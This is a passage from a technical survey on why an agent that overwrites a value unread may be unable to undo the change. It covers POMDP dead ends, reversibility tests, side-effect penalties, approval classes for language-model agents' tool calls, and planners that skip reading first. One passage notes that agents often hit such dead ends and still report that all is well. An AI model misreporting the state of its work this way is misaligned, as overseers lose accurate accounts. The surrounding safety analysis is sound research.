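The overwritten setting doesn't quite fit any of the three types unless the model forbids guessing, in which case it fits the third. Neither (30, 45) nor (60, 45) is a dead end, and an agent free to write any value will guess right half the time. Brafman and Shani give an example where guessing is forbidden. A patient has one of n diseases, each with its own test and treatment. The wrong treatment causes further damage, so their model allows a treatment only when the patient has the matching disease. If the model of the service likewise allows "restore 30" only when the original was 30, the agent can't use either repair until it knows which is right.

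Human observation is more limited here than in the locked aisle, because a person who reads the setting will see 45, just as the agent does. An administrator can look up the old value if it survives on a disk that the agent has no permission to read. If there is no other record, the only person who can help is someone who remembers the value, whose memory is also a copy.

An agent with no help available may still reach the goal from some starting states, even when no plan reaches it from all of them. *Unavoidable deadends in deterministic partially observable contingent planning* (Shtutland, Shmaryahu and colleagues, 2023) studies such problems and adapts existing planners to them in two ways. An *active* planner first finds out whether the true state is solvable, while a *lazy* planner heads for the goal and identifies dead ends as it meets them.

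Whether an active or a lazy agent does better should depend on how much effort checking takes and how much harm a failed attempt does. Suppose an agent has overwritten the settings of fifty services without reading them, and only some of those services keep a log of old values. An active agent would check which services have logs before repairing any, while a lazy one would start the repairs and find out along the way. If nearly all the services have logs, the lazy agent saves fifty checks. But if each repair attempt adds entries to a log of limited size, the lazy agent could push out entries it still needs.

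### A test for informational dead ends

A dead end is *informational* if it is caused by missing information. This is the case if, whatever the earlier state was, truthfully telling the agent that state and changing nothing else would give it a plan that is sure to work.

Let b be the agent's belief state, and let bₓ be the set of states in b that the agent could be in if the earlier state was x. A dead end is informational if no plan is sure to succeed from b, but for every possible x, some plan is sure to succeed from bₓ.

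| Situation | Would a truthful answer be enough? |
|---|---|
| The agent overwrote the setting unread, and no copy exists | Yes. Told "30", it writes 30 |
| The flip problem | Yes. Told that p was false, it flips once |
| The agent deleted a file, and no copy exists | Yes, if the answer includes the file's whole contents |
| A robot is locked in an aisle | No. It still needs someone to open the door |
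| The agent overwrote the setting unread and has since lost permission to write | No. It needs the answer and the permission |

The flip problem passes the test even though none of its actions destroys information. To establish that an action caused an informational dead end, one also has to check the agent's belief state before the action. If the agent had a plan that was sure to work before the action and is in an informational dead end after it, the action removed evidence needed for the repair.

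The answer is hypothetical, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on whether anyone could supply it, but the repair depends on that heavily. A colleague may be able to answer "Was it 30 or 60?" from memory, but usually can't answer "What was in the file?"

A related problem is to find the least that an agent would have to observe. In *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu (2017) start from a model in which some observations are still undefined. They ask whether adding at most a given number of new observations would let an agent with a given amount of memory reach its goal with probability 1. In their example, an agent starts in the leftmost of three cells in a row and must pick up a treasure in the rightmost. It loses if it tries to pick up the treasure anywhere else or hits a wall. If all the cells look the same, the agent needs three memory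 states, because it has to count two moves to the right before grabbing the treasure. If the rightmost cell looks different, two memory states are enough, so memory can substitute for a sensor and vice versa.

*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* describes a small example in which choosing observations that separate the states requiring different actions is not enough.

The example in that 2026 paper has four starting states and a trap, and the designer may use only two observations. Two of the starting states call for the same action, yet the only sensors that work give them different observations. If those two share an observation, each of the other two states has to share an observation with them or with each other, and in every such arrangement the agent sometimes takes an action that leads into the trap.

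### Is this a separate kind of irreversibility?

Any partially observable problem can be rewritten as a fully observable one whose states are belief states. In the rewritten problem, the blind write leads to a dead end, a state from which no path reaches the goal. A skeptic could therefore argue that nothing here is new, because the ordinary theory of dead ends already covers this case.

This is mathematically correct, and it is useful because the same algorithms find both kinds of dead end. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) includes a result that shows the effect of this rewriting. If one policy is sure to win from one belief state and another policy is sure to win from a second, some single policy is sure to win from both, because the agent knows which belief state it is in and can choose accordingly. This isn't true of states of the world.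 "Write 30" wins from (30, 45) and "write 60" wins from (60, 45), but no policy wins from both, since the agent would have to know which state it was in.

The rewriting leaves out the cause and the remedy, though, which a person dealing with the problem needs to know. Suppose two agents each face a service that originally stored 30 and now stores 45, and only one of them read the setting before it changed. That agent can repair the service and the other can't, but nobody could tell this by inspecting the service, which is in the same condition in both cases. The second agent only needs to be told the original value, whereas no message will get a robot out of a locked aisle.

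Prevention also differs, since the robot has to stay out of the aisle, while the agent can still write 45 as long as it reads first.

Whether an agent is in a dead end depends on the actions available to it. If it can call an administrator who knows the old value, it faces a difficult step but not a dead end. The same is true of a robot that can call someone with a key. It is useful to distinguish dead ends where the missing action would have to change the world from those where it would only have to inform the agent.

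### Repair by trial and test

So far, a wrong guess has been final. Now suppose a client program connects to the service only when the setting has its original value. The agent can write 30, try the client, and write 60 if the client doesn't connect.

With k equally likely candidates, the right one is equally likely to be first, second, or anywhere else in the order in which the agent tries them. The average number of writes is therefore

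(1 + 2 + … + k) / k = (k + 1) / 2.

The average is 1.5 writes for two candidates and 50.5 for a hundred. If some candidates are more likely than others, the agent should try the most likely first. When nine services in ten use 30 and the rest use 60, trying 30 first takes 1.1 writes on average.

The agent can still recover the old value after the blind write because the client's behavior depends on it, so this belief state is not a dead end. But the agent must now work through the candidates, when a single read before the write would have been enough.

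The number of writes needed roughly doubles with each additional bit of uncertainty, so finding a random 128-bit code would take about 1.7 × 10³⁸ writes on average. A more informative test would greatly reduce this number. If the client reported "too high" or "too low", the agent could halve the range each time and find one value among a hundred in at most seven writes.

Wrong guesses may also do damage. The agent makes (k − 1)/2 of them on average, so if each does equal harm, the agent can compare the expected total harm with the value of a successful repair. If starting is worthwhile, so is continuing after a failure, because fewer candidates remain and the expected remaining harm is smaller.

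Even when an agent could eventually succeed by trying every candidate, a limit on attempts can leave it with no plan that is sure to succeed. If an account locks after three wrong passwords and there are ten equally likely candidates, the agent gets in only 30% of the time, even if each attempt reliably shows whether the password is right. In the medical example, the agent may get only one attempt if the first wrong treatment could be fatal.

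The other is an unreliable test. Suppose the right value always passes, but each wrong value also passes with probability f, and the agent stops at the first pass. It ends with the right value only if every wrong value it tried before that one failed. Averaging over the possible positions of the right value gives a success rate of

(1 − (1 − f)ᵏ) / (kf).

With ten candidates and a test that wrongly passes one bad value in ten, the success rate is about 65%. That is much better than the 10% chance of a blind guess, but the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded.

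A test that sometimes fails the *right* value is less of a problem. For example, a nightly job might always fail under the wrong setting and succeed half the time under the right one. The agent can alternate between 30 and 60 until the job succeeds, which takes three and a half nights on average. No number of nights is certain to be enough, but the job eventually succeeds with probability 1, so the agent reaches its goal *almost surely*. This is slightly weaker than reaching it in every conceivable run, but just as good for most purposes. The two are equivalent when actions and observations have fixed results, as in the original service.

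### Finding the belief states to avoid

A program can work out which belief states are dead ends by searching over sets of possible states, because the probabilities of those states don't matter. Junges and colleagues use the fact that if the agent can reach its goal almost surely from one belief state, it can do so from any other with the same set of possible states.

This leaves a finite number of sets. An action leads from one set to another if some state in the first could lead to some state in the second with the matching observation. The program then computes the *winning region*, all the sets from which the agent can reach the goal almost surely. One way to find it is to start with every set and repeatedly discard those from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, along with any action that might lead to a discarded set. The winning region is the collection of sets left when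 there is nothing more to discard.

For the service after the test, the sets {(30, 45)} and {(60, 45)} are both winning, since one write reaches the goal. From the set that contains both states, the agent can write 30, 45 or 60. Each write leads to a set of two states with the same current value and different originals, so reading returns the same number for both. The agent can move among these three sets but can't leave them, and none consists only of goal states, so the program discards all three.

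Before the test, the agent's belief is {(30, 30), (60, 60)}. Any write leads to one of the discarded sets, and stopping would leave the test undone. Reading leads to {(30, 30)} or {(60, 60)}, both of which are winning. Junges and colleagues use the term *shield* for a program that blocks every action that could take the agent outside the winning region. Here, a shield would permit only the read at first, then allow "write 45" as soon as the reply came back. Junges and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield will almost surely reach the goal even if it chooses at random among the permitted actions.

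Every nonempty subset of a winning set is also winning. A truthful answer only removes possibilities, so it can't make a solvable problem unsolvable.

The difficulty is the number of sets, because a system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states. The service has six states and so at most 63 sets, but twenty yes-or-no facts are enough for about a million states, and the number of sets then has more than 300,000 digits. Junges and colleagues tried two methods. One represents all the sets in a compressed form and finds the complete winning region, but it still becomes impractical on large problems. The other works backward from the goal and looks for simple policies that need no memory. Whenever it finds one, it adds a shortcut, a single move that stands for following that policy to the end, and then searches again.

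A small maze shows why the shortcuts help. Three cells look identical to the agent. In the middle one it must go south to reach the goal, and in the outer two it must go north, because south leads to a trap. A policy without memory has to treat all three cells alike, so it fails. But the program can first find a policy that wins from the maze's upper corners, which look different. The plan for the outer cells is then to go north and use that policy as a shortcut.

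This method handled problems with billions of sets. It never wrongly reports a belief state as winning, but it may miss some that are. It can therefore prove that a repair is possible, but its failure to find one doesn't prove a dead end.

### How hard the problem is in general

Deciding whether an agent can reach its goal almost surely is EXPTIME-complete, as Chatterjee and colleagues recount, so no algorithm can avoid the explosion in every case. They study which observations to add, a problem that is only NP-complete when the number of new observations and the agent's memory are modestly limited. Such problems are still hard in the worst case, but general-purpose logic solvers often do well on them, and the one they used handled models with ten thousand states.

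Under partial observability, computing the best achievable probability of reaching a goal is harder than deciding whether the agent can be certain of reaching it. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known results. The probability can be computed in polynomial time if the agent can see the state, but if it can't, no algorithm can even approximate the probability for every problem. Nor can any algorithm always tell a problem in which the agent can succeed more than two-thirds of the time from one in which it can succeed less than one-third of the time. An algorithm can decide whether a repair can be made certain because it needs to consider only which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of those. To compute how likely the best repair is to work, it has to follow exact beliefs, and an agent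 may pass through infinitely many.

Some restricted classes of problem are easier. In *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), the agent is bound to learn the full current state eventually, and an exponential-time algorithm can then approximate the best chance of reaching a chosen set of fully known states. The overwritten setting isn't in this class, because its full state includes the original value, which nothing will ever reveal.

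The service belongs to a different class, in which actions and observations have fixed results and only the starting state is uncertain. Fijalkow and colleagues note that only finitely many beliefs can then arise, so a program can compute the best probability exactly, although the number of beliefs may be exponential. Solvers for this class keep improving. Schutz, You and colleagues report a high success rate on large problems in *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs*.

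Fijalkow and colleagues introduce a wider class, in which the present state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Observations may be noisy, as with the nightly job, but once an agent knows the state, it always will, and an algorithm can approximate the best probability of success to any desired accuracy. A server whose settings other programs can change without notice falls outside this class, because a value the agent read a minute ago may already be out of date.

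## Why a reversible action may still be impossible for the agent to undo

An agent that runs "write 45" without first reading the old value may be unable to undo the command, because it may not know which value to restore. The command still counts as reversible under a test that considers each possible earlier state separately and looks for a sequence of actions that leads back to it. Researchers have proposed several tests of reversibility, and only some of them detect this problem.

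### One reverse plan or several

In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) studied how an agent can return to the state it was in just before a series of actions. They point out that this differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown. Their solution is a reverse plan, a sequence of actions that always leads back to the earlier state, sometimes only if certain facts hold.

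*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proposed a broader notion of reversibility and introduced the term *uniform reversibility* for the case where one reverse plan works regardless of the state before the action. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) formally defines both. As before, let δ(s, a) be the state that follows action a in state s. Let δ(s, π) be the state that follows a sequence of actions π, and let φ be a condition that some states meet.

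- Action a is *φ-reversible* if, for every state s that meets φ and permits a, there is a sequence π such that δ(δ(s, a), π) = s.
- Action a is *uniformly φ-reversible* if there is a sequence π such that, for every state s that meets φ and permits a, δ(δ(s, a), π) = s.

Only the order of the words differs. Plain reversibility lets π vary with s, while uniform reversibility requires one π for every s.

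A toggle switch is uniformly reversible because a second press always undoes the first. "Write 45" is reversible, but not uniformly, because the plan π that undoes it is "write 30" or "write 60" depending on the old value. It becomes uniformly reversible if φ is "the setting is 30", which an agent knows if it read the setting before writing and got 30.

A reversible action may be impossible for the agent to undo if it merges two different states into one, because no fixed sequence of actions can lead from that state back to both. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues) uses this argument to prove that a reverse plan that works for every earlier state can't set any fact that the original action's precondition doesn't specify.

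In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber find reverse plans in advance by giving the planner a second copy of every fact, frozen at its starting value. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that changes the state and afterward makes every fact match its frozen copy. The sequence includes no observations, and its actions can't depend on the copies, which exist only in the planner's model, so the same sequence must work for every starting state. This method would find no reverse plan for "write 45" in the service.

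### Commands that contain the old value

In one example, a robot throws a block from location L toward location L1, but its aim is poor and the block may land anywhere. The plan "carry the block to L" reverses the throw wherever the block lands, although the throw looks much harder to undo than an overwritten setting. The plan works because the throw command includes the block's starting location. If the command were only "throw the block to L1", the robot would have to remember L or look it up.

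The service could offer a similar command, "change 30 to 45", that fails unless the current value is 30. Programmers call this compare-and-swap. An agent that knows the command succeeded also knows that the old value was 30, so it can undo the change. If the command fails, the agent can try "change 60 to 45", so it never needs a separate read.

Chrpa and colleagues prove their main theorem only for actions of this kind, whose preconditions fix the current value of everything they change. "Drive from A to B", for example, requires the truck to be at A. Such an action can't merge two different states, because any two states that permit it agree on everything it changes and so must differ in something it leaves alone. By the theorem, the action is uniformly reversible in every state that permits it exactly when some reverse plan involves only the variables in its precondition, which makes the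 search for a reverse plan much smaller. The theorem doesn't cover "Write 45", which changes a value that its precondition doesn't mention.

### When the missing fact is still visible

A reverse plan can also depend on the earlier state without requiring the agent to remember anything. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, by Daum, Torralba and colleagues, examines an action that switches off an instrument on a satellite. Switching it back on loses its calibration, so the satellite must turn to a calibration target, recalibrate, and turn back. The right moves depend on where the satellite was pointing, but switching the instrument off didn't change that, so the undo plan can check the direction and branch on it.

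Daum and colleagues use *environment variables* for facts that an action doesn't set and *overwritten variables* for facts that it sets but its precondition doesn't constrain.

| Action | What the agent needs to know to undo it | Where it can find this afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Toggle a switch | Nothing about the earlier position | – |
| Change 30 to 45 | The old value | In its own command |
| Switch off the satellite's instrument | The satellite's direction | The satellite still points that way |
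| Write 45 | The old value | Nowhere, unless a copy exists |

When an action overwrites variables, the program creates a separate planning problem for each combination of old values and includes those values in the goal. The action "write 45" would give two problems, "get back to 30" and "get back to 60". Each can be solved in one step, so the program would report that the action can be undone.

That answer is correct for their purpose, which is to find out which actions can lead to dead ends and to warn administrators of cloud services about operations with permanent effects. An administrator who gets the answer before acting can write down the old value. For an agent that has already overwritten it, the planner would have to solve a single problem in which the old value is unknown and unobservable, and "write 45" would not solve that problem.

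Daum and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, *rectifiability*, which requires only reaching a state at least as good as the earlier one. In their models, no action or goal requires a fact to be false, so having more true facts never hurts. The planner can therefore ignore the old values of the overwritten variables and make all of them true. Suppose an agent has switched off a set of optional features without checking which were on. It can safely switch them all on if no one minds extra features, but not if the features are permissions to read private files. The method also doesn't help with a setting that must be exactly 30 or exactly 60.

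### Relative reachability

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by collecting reward, have used reversibility to discourage unwanted side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when an action makes other states harder to reach. If sₜ is the current state and s′ₜ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, the penalty is proportional to

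d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent could get from x to y. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ over all policies, where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent cannot reach y from x, R(x; y) = 0. The formula averages over every state s and counts only losses, so opening up new states never makes up for closing off others.

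When γ is close to 1, the formula gives little or no penalty to an overwrite that the agent may be unable to undo. Let S contain the service's three settings, 30, 45 and 60, and let the original be 30. If the agent does nothing, 30 has reachability 1, and 45 and 60 each have reachability γ. After "write 45", 45 has reachability 1, and 30 and 60 each have reachability γ. Only 30 has become less reachable, so the penalty is (1 − γ)/3. This is about 0.003 when γ = 0.99 and zero when γ = 1. If writing 45 permanently froze the setting, the penalty at γ = 1 would be two-thirds.

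The penalty is the same whether or not the agent read the setting first. Adding the original value to the state, as in the six-state model, doesn't change this. The states with original value 30 are just as reachable from (30, 45) as from (30, 30), apart from one extra step, and the states with original value 60 are unreachable from both. The penalty is the same because R is computed with a different policy for each target, the one that writes 30 when the target is 30 and the one that writes 60 when the target is 60. The agent has to choose between those policies without knowing which state it should restore.

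A natural repair is to apply the same formula to belief states, but this makes matters worse. The agent can have ten beliefs about the service. In four it doesn't know the original value: the setting is either untouched and unread, or known to be 30, 45 or 60 now. In the other six it knows both the original and the current value. Before acting, the agent can be sure of reaching any of the first four, and it has a one-half chance of reaching each of the other six, depending on what a read returns. With γ = 1:

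- A blind write puts the untouched belief out of reach, along with all six informed beliefs. The penalty is (1 + 6 × ½)/10 = 0.40.
- A read that returns 30 puts all four ignorant beliefs out of reach, along with the three in which the original was 60. The penalty is (4 + 3 × ½)/10 = 0.55.

So the agent would pay more for looking than for overwriting, because the formula treats the loss of ignorance as a side effect.

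The penalty should instead measure the drop in the agent's best chance of restoring the original value. If two original values are equally likely, the drop is one-half for a blind write and zero for a read or for a write that follows a read. The drawback is that someone has to specify what might need restoring, which relative reachability is designed to avoid by averaging over all states.

Later work on side effects has used partial observability to model a different unknown. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), the agent doesn't learn its true objective until a later step, so it has a reason to keep its options open. But if the objective turned out to be "set the service to 30", learning it would also give the agent the value it had lost. The problem is harder when the agent knows from the start that it must restore the old value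 but never learns what that value was.

### Five classes for tool calls

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of language-model agents into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
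| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action affects access or availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that no one can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

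An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history the agent can access or in a copy made before the action. The agent must already have permission to restore that state. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A blind write without a log fails the first requirement, even though the service would let the agent write back either possible old value.

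An operator can move an action into R1 by declaring what to copy, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy. The system must confirm the copy before the action goes ahead. If copying fails, the action goes back to its original class.

This rule requires the old value to exist somewhere, but the classifier doesn't track what the agent has read. If the agent read "30" a moment ago, that doesn't count as a copy unless the operator has declared it one. This caution is sensible because text in an agent's memory may not last. Reads do count when preventing leaks. Once the agent has read any data, including a value it could use to repair an overwrite, a session guard treats every action that could send data out as R4 unless all its destinations are on an approved list.

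The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning it deals with outside parties. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels to their own classes and compared the results with their registry of 536 tools. They found comparable labels for 481 tools, and the two classifications differed for 118 of these. Under the labels, 20 tools would have run without the approval required under the registry, and 41 would have needed approval that the registry did not require.

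The conversion puts a closed-world, non-destructive tool in R1, although its labels don't show that anyone recorded the earlier state. The registry isn't a reliable standard either. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, the ratings matched the registry for 75 of 148 tools. The sample included all 31 of the registry's R1 tools, and the reviewer moved 30 of them to riskier classes. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could perform the recovery, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

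*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division into reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions for agents that operate ordinary apps. A user can also mark facts that must not change, and a separate program checks new screenshots to confirm that the marked fields still show the same values. This check can detect a changed setting only if something recorded the old value before the change.

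### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether saved information was enough for recovery. In one experiment, an agent edited a file after the test program had saved the original, and in some cases another person then made a later edit. The researchers tried three ways of recovering on four versions of the file:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if no one has edited since | Merge the versions |
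|---|---|---|---|
| No one else edits | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | No recovery, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | No recovery, later edit kept | No recovery, later edit kept |

Each result held for all four versions. Restoring the saved file always brought back the earlier state exactly, which was a problem in the last two rows because that state didn't include the other person's work. The same could happen to the service. If an administrator changes the setting from 45 to 50 after the agent's test, and the agent then restores its saved value of 30, it undoes the administrator's change as well as its own.

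The experiment closest to the service used a database. The agent's update took effect immediately, so a later "rollback" command had nothing to undo. If the old value had been saved, the test program could restore it with an update that applied only if no one had changed the row since the agent's update. This worked in every trial where the row had no later edits. When someone had edited the row, the newer value stayed in place.

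Another experiment shows how an undo command can pass for a toggle when it is really an overwrite. Git, a system for tracking versions of code, has a staging area that holds the version of each file due to go into the next commit. The tool `git_reset` removes a file from the staging area, and adding the file again seems to reverse this. It did when the staged version matched the file on disk. When the two differed, adding the file again staged the version on disk instead. The reverse plan worked only for some earlier states, and after the reset the staging area no longer showed which kind it had been. (Git often keeps the lost version for a while as an unlabeled object. The study didn't count such objects as part of the state it measured, so another route to recovery may have existed.)

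Whether an action destroys information can also depend on software the agent knows little about. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

These cases were chosen to test particular claims about recovery, mostly with two or four versions of each, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. But they show that a general promise such as "Git commits are reversible" can be false. The documented way of undoing a commit worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit completed a merge, the markers that recorded the merge in progress were lost.

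### Cutting back the agent's text

*Revisable by Design* also divides actions into classes, to let a user change the instructions while an agent is working. Actions in class I, "idempotent", don't change the world. Those in class R have an exact inverse. Those in class K have no exact inverse, but the agent can compensate for them, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email. Those in class X have no practical compensation.

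The equation for class I requires that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Write 45" meets this condition, so a program that tested only the equation would put a blind overwrite in the safest class, although the verbal definition excludes it.

The equation for class R requires a single inverse that undoes the action from every state (uniform reversibility), so "write 45" fails. "Set flag", given as an example of the class with "unset flag" as its inverse, also fails. If the flag was already set, setting it changes nothing, and unsetting it then clears the flag instead of restoring its original state. The example works only if the agent knows the flag was off, and the scheme doesn't require the agent to check.

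When a user's new instruction conflicts with something the agent has done, the algorithm finds the earliest conflicting action in class K or X. It reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it, cuts the agent's text back to just before that action, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this produced results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated and came with their classes already assigned, so the runs show that the algorithm saves work when the classes are right. They don't test whether an agent can find the old value it needs for a repair.

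As printed, the algorithm also undoes actions in the order the agent took them. Suppose the agent replaced 30 with 45 and later replaced 45 with 50. Undoing the first write restores 30, but undoing the second then restores 45, when the final value should be 30. The recovery algorithm of Eiter and colleagues gets the correct value because it works backward from the last action.

The larger problem is assuming that the agent can always recover what it knew. Suppose an agent emails users about a maintenance test, reads a setting as 30, and changes it to 45. The user then says that no one should have been told. The email is the earliest action that conflicts with this, so the algorithm sends a correction, restores the setting, and then deletes everything from the email onward, including the reading of 30. The algorithm is right to make the repairs before the deletion, and if both repairs succeed,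 the agent no longer needs the deleted text.

But suppose the service is restarting and the write of 30 fails. The printed algorithm doesn't check whether a reversal succeeded. It takes the current state of the world, in which the setting is still 45, and cuts the text anyway. If there was no log, the deleted reply was the last copy of the old value, so cutting the text is itself an information-destroying action.

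The service here will accept 30 as soon as it restarts, so the only thing stopping the agent from undoing its change is that it doesn't know the number. *Revisable by Design*, by contrast, concludes that "epistemic state is never the bottleneck", because the real limit is what the agent has already done to the world.

The surrounding program could avoid this by saving the full text before shortening it, or by carrying forward a list of unfinished repairs. But a saved transcript helps only if the agent has a reason to open it, and the shortened text no longer mentions that the agent ever interacted with the service.

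## Why an agent may not know that repair has become impossible

An agent that has overwritten the setting without reading it can still help by stopping and telling someone that the old value is gone, but only if it knows this. In principle, an agent with a correct model could work out that no plan is sure to succeed, because its belief state depends only on what it has done and observed. In practice, agents often reach such dead ends without expecting them and then report that all is well.

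### Planning as if the answer will turn up

Finding the best plan over belief states takes a great deal of computing, so many planners use shortcuts. One of the oldest, known as QMDP, comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. QMDP first solves the easier problem in which the agent can see the state. Let V(s) be the most reward an agent could expect from state s if it could always see the state, and let γ be the discount factor, as before. The value of taking action a in state s is then

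Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′).

An agent with belief b takes the action with the highest average value,

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

The belief b is correct and includes all of the agent's present uncertainty. But V(s′) is the value for an agent that can see s′, so the formula in effect assumes that all partial observability disappears after a single step, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains. The scores can therefore be too high but never too low.

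Suppose each write to the service costs c, each read costs r, and stopping with the right value earns 1, with no discounting. The agent has already written 45 without reading and run the test. If it now writes 30 and the original was 30, it can stop, for a total of 1 − c. If the original was 60, QMDP assumes that the agent will learn this and write 60, for a total of 1 − 2c. The average is 1 − 1.5c, and writing 60 scores the same. Stopping at 45 earns nothing, so the agent guesses and writes, say, 30.

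Stopping is now worth ½. But the agent's belief about the original value has not changed, so writing either value still scores 1 − 1.5c, which is more than ½ whenever c is below ⅓. The agent writes again, finds itself with the same choice, and never stops. With c = 0.1, every further write scores 0.85 against 0.5 for stopping, and after ten writes the agent has spent as much as a successful repair would earn. (This assumes that a read costs more than a write. If it costs less, the agent ends up reading the setting forever.)

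The same assumption leads the agent into this position. Before the overwrite, the whole task takes two writes, one for the test and one for the repair:

| First action | QMDP's score | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 − 2c − r | 1 − 2c − r |
| Write 45 unread | 1 − 2c | ½ − 2c |

QMDP values the read correctly but overvalues the blind write by ½, because it assumes the agent will learn the original value just after the write. It therefore skips the read unless reads are free. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) notes more generally that a QMDP agent reduces its uncertainty only as a side effect of other actions.

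QMDP does account for some risks, though. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) discusses a well-known problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, opening the other gives 0, and listening gives −1 and reveals where the tiger is. If opening a door ends the game, QMDP listens, because it averages each action's value over the tiger's possible locations before choosing, which gives 50 for each door and 99 for listening. The paper concludes instead that QMDP would open a door at random, because an agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen.

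QMDP can avoid dead ends in the world, but it does not detect belief-state dead ends. In the tiger problem, opening the wrong door leads to a state that is bad even for an agent that can see the state, and this lowers the average for opening that door. In the service example, writing 45 leads only to states that such an agent could easily repair, so the average for writing 45 is not lowered in the same way.

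The other example from Arora and colleagues is closer to the service. A drone has to find a car in one of nine cells. Moving to the next cell has a cost of 1, while climbing has a cost of 2 and lets the drone see the whole grid. A planner that expects to learn the car's position anyway has no reason to climb.

Hindsight optimization has the same flaw. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to planning under uncertainty. The planner samples ways the uncertainty might turn out, makes a separate plan for each as if it knew the outcome, and takes the action that does best on average. For the service, one plan is "write 45, run the test, write 30" and the other is "write 45, run the test, write 60". Neither includes a read, and both begin with "write 45", so the agent writes 45. The plans differ only in their last step, and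 by then the agent cannot tell which one to follow.

These shortcuts remain popular because they often work. Yoon and colleagues report that their planner beat several others on many problems, but they also give examples where the approach fails. *QMDP-Net* (2017) reports that QMDP guided a simulated robot to its goal in at least 97% of runs on grids with scattered obstacles, where the robot learns its position by moving. In a maze, the success rate fell to 63.2%. Turning left was best from some of the robot's possible positions and turning right from others. Averaged over those positions, both turns scored worse than staying put, so the robot stayed put, learned nothing, and faced the same choice again.

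Multiplying the cost of "stay" by fifty and the cost of "turn right" by ten in the planner's model compensated for its false assumption and raised the success rate to 93.0%, measured with the original costs. Raising the cost of a write above ⅓ would also end the loop in the service example, but no write cost would make QMDP read the setting first.

### Looking too little before acting

A planner that does keep track of future beliefs can still miss the value of a read. POMCP, a widely used planner, estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains why this method tends to undervalue information. Gathering information delays the reward, so the planner spends most of its simulations on other actions. The benefit also appears only in simulations where the agent goes on to use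 what it learned. For the service, the agent would have to read the number, write 45, run the test, write back the number it read, and stop. In nearly every other continuation, the read looks like a wasted step. The estimates would become accurate with unlimited time, but real planners have to act sooner.

*Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Shani, 2024) addresses this with a quick estimate of the remaining cost that includes the sensing actions a plan will need. It is slower to compute than QMDP's estimate, but with it the planner needed about a tenth as many simulated runs before its values settled.

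The estimate ignores that actions can make things false, which keeps it quick to compute. In this simplified world, the service would hold both 30 and 45 after the write, so a later read would still reveal the 30. The estimate therefore counts the read as necessary without showing that it has to come before the write. The search it guides uses the real effects of each action, so it can still find the right order.

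Language-model agents don't compute such scores, but some of them also act too soon. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a version of the tiger problem in which listening costs 1 and is right 85% of the time, the safe door earns 10, and the tiger costs 100. The model played 40 games in each of three setups:

- With only the latest observation in its prompt, it opened a door on its first turn in every game and chose safely in 32.
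- With a summary of its beliefs that it wrote and updated in its own words, it did exactly the same.
- With the probabilities from a separate belief-tracking module, it listened 1.45 times per game on average and chose safely in 38.

Opening a door after one reading loses 6.5 points on average, since 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If two readings agree, the chance of choosing safely rises to 97%, and the average becomes a gain of 6.7 points. The model lost points because it acted on a single reading, and keeping a belief in words did not make it wait longer before acting.

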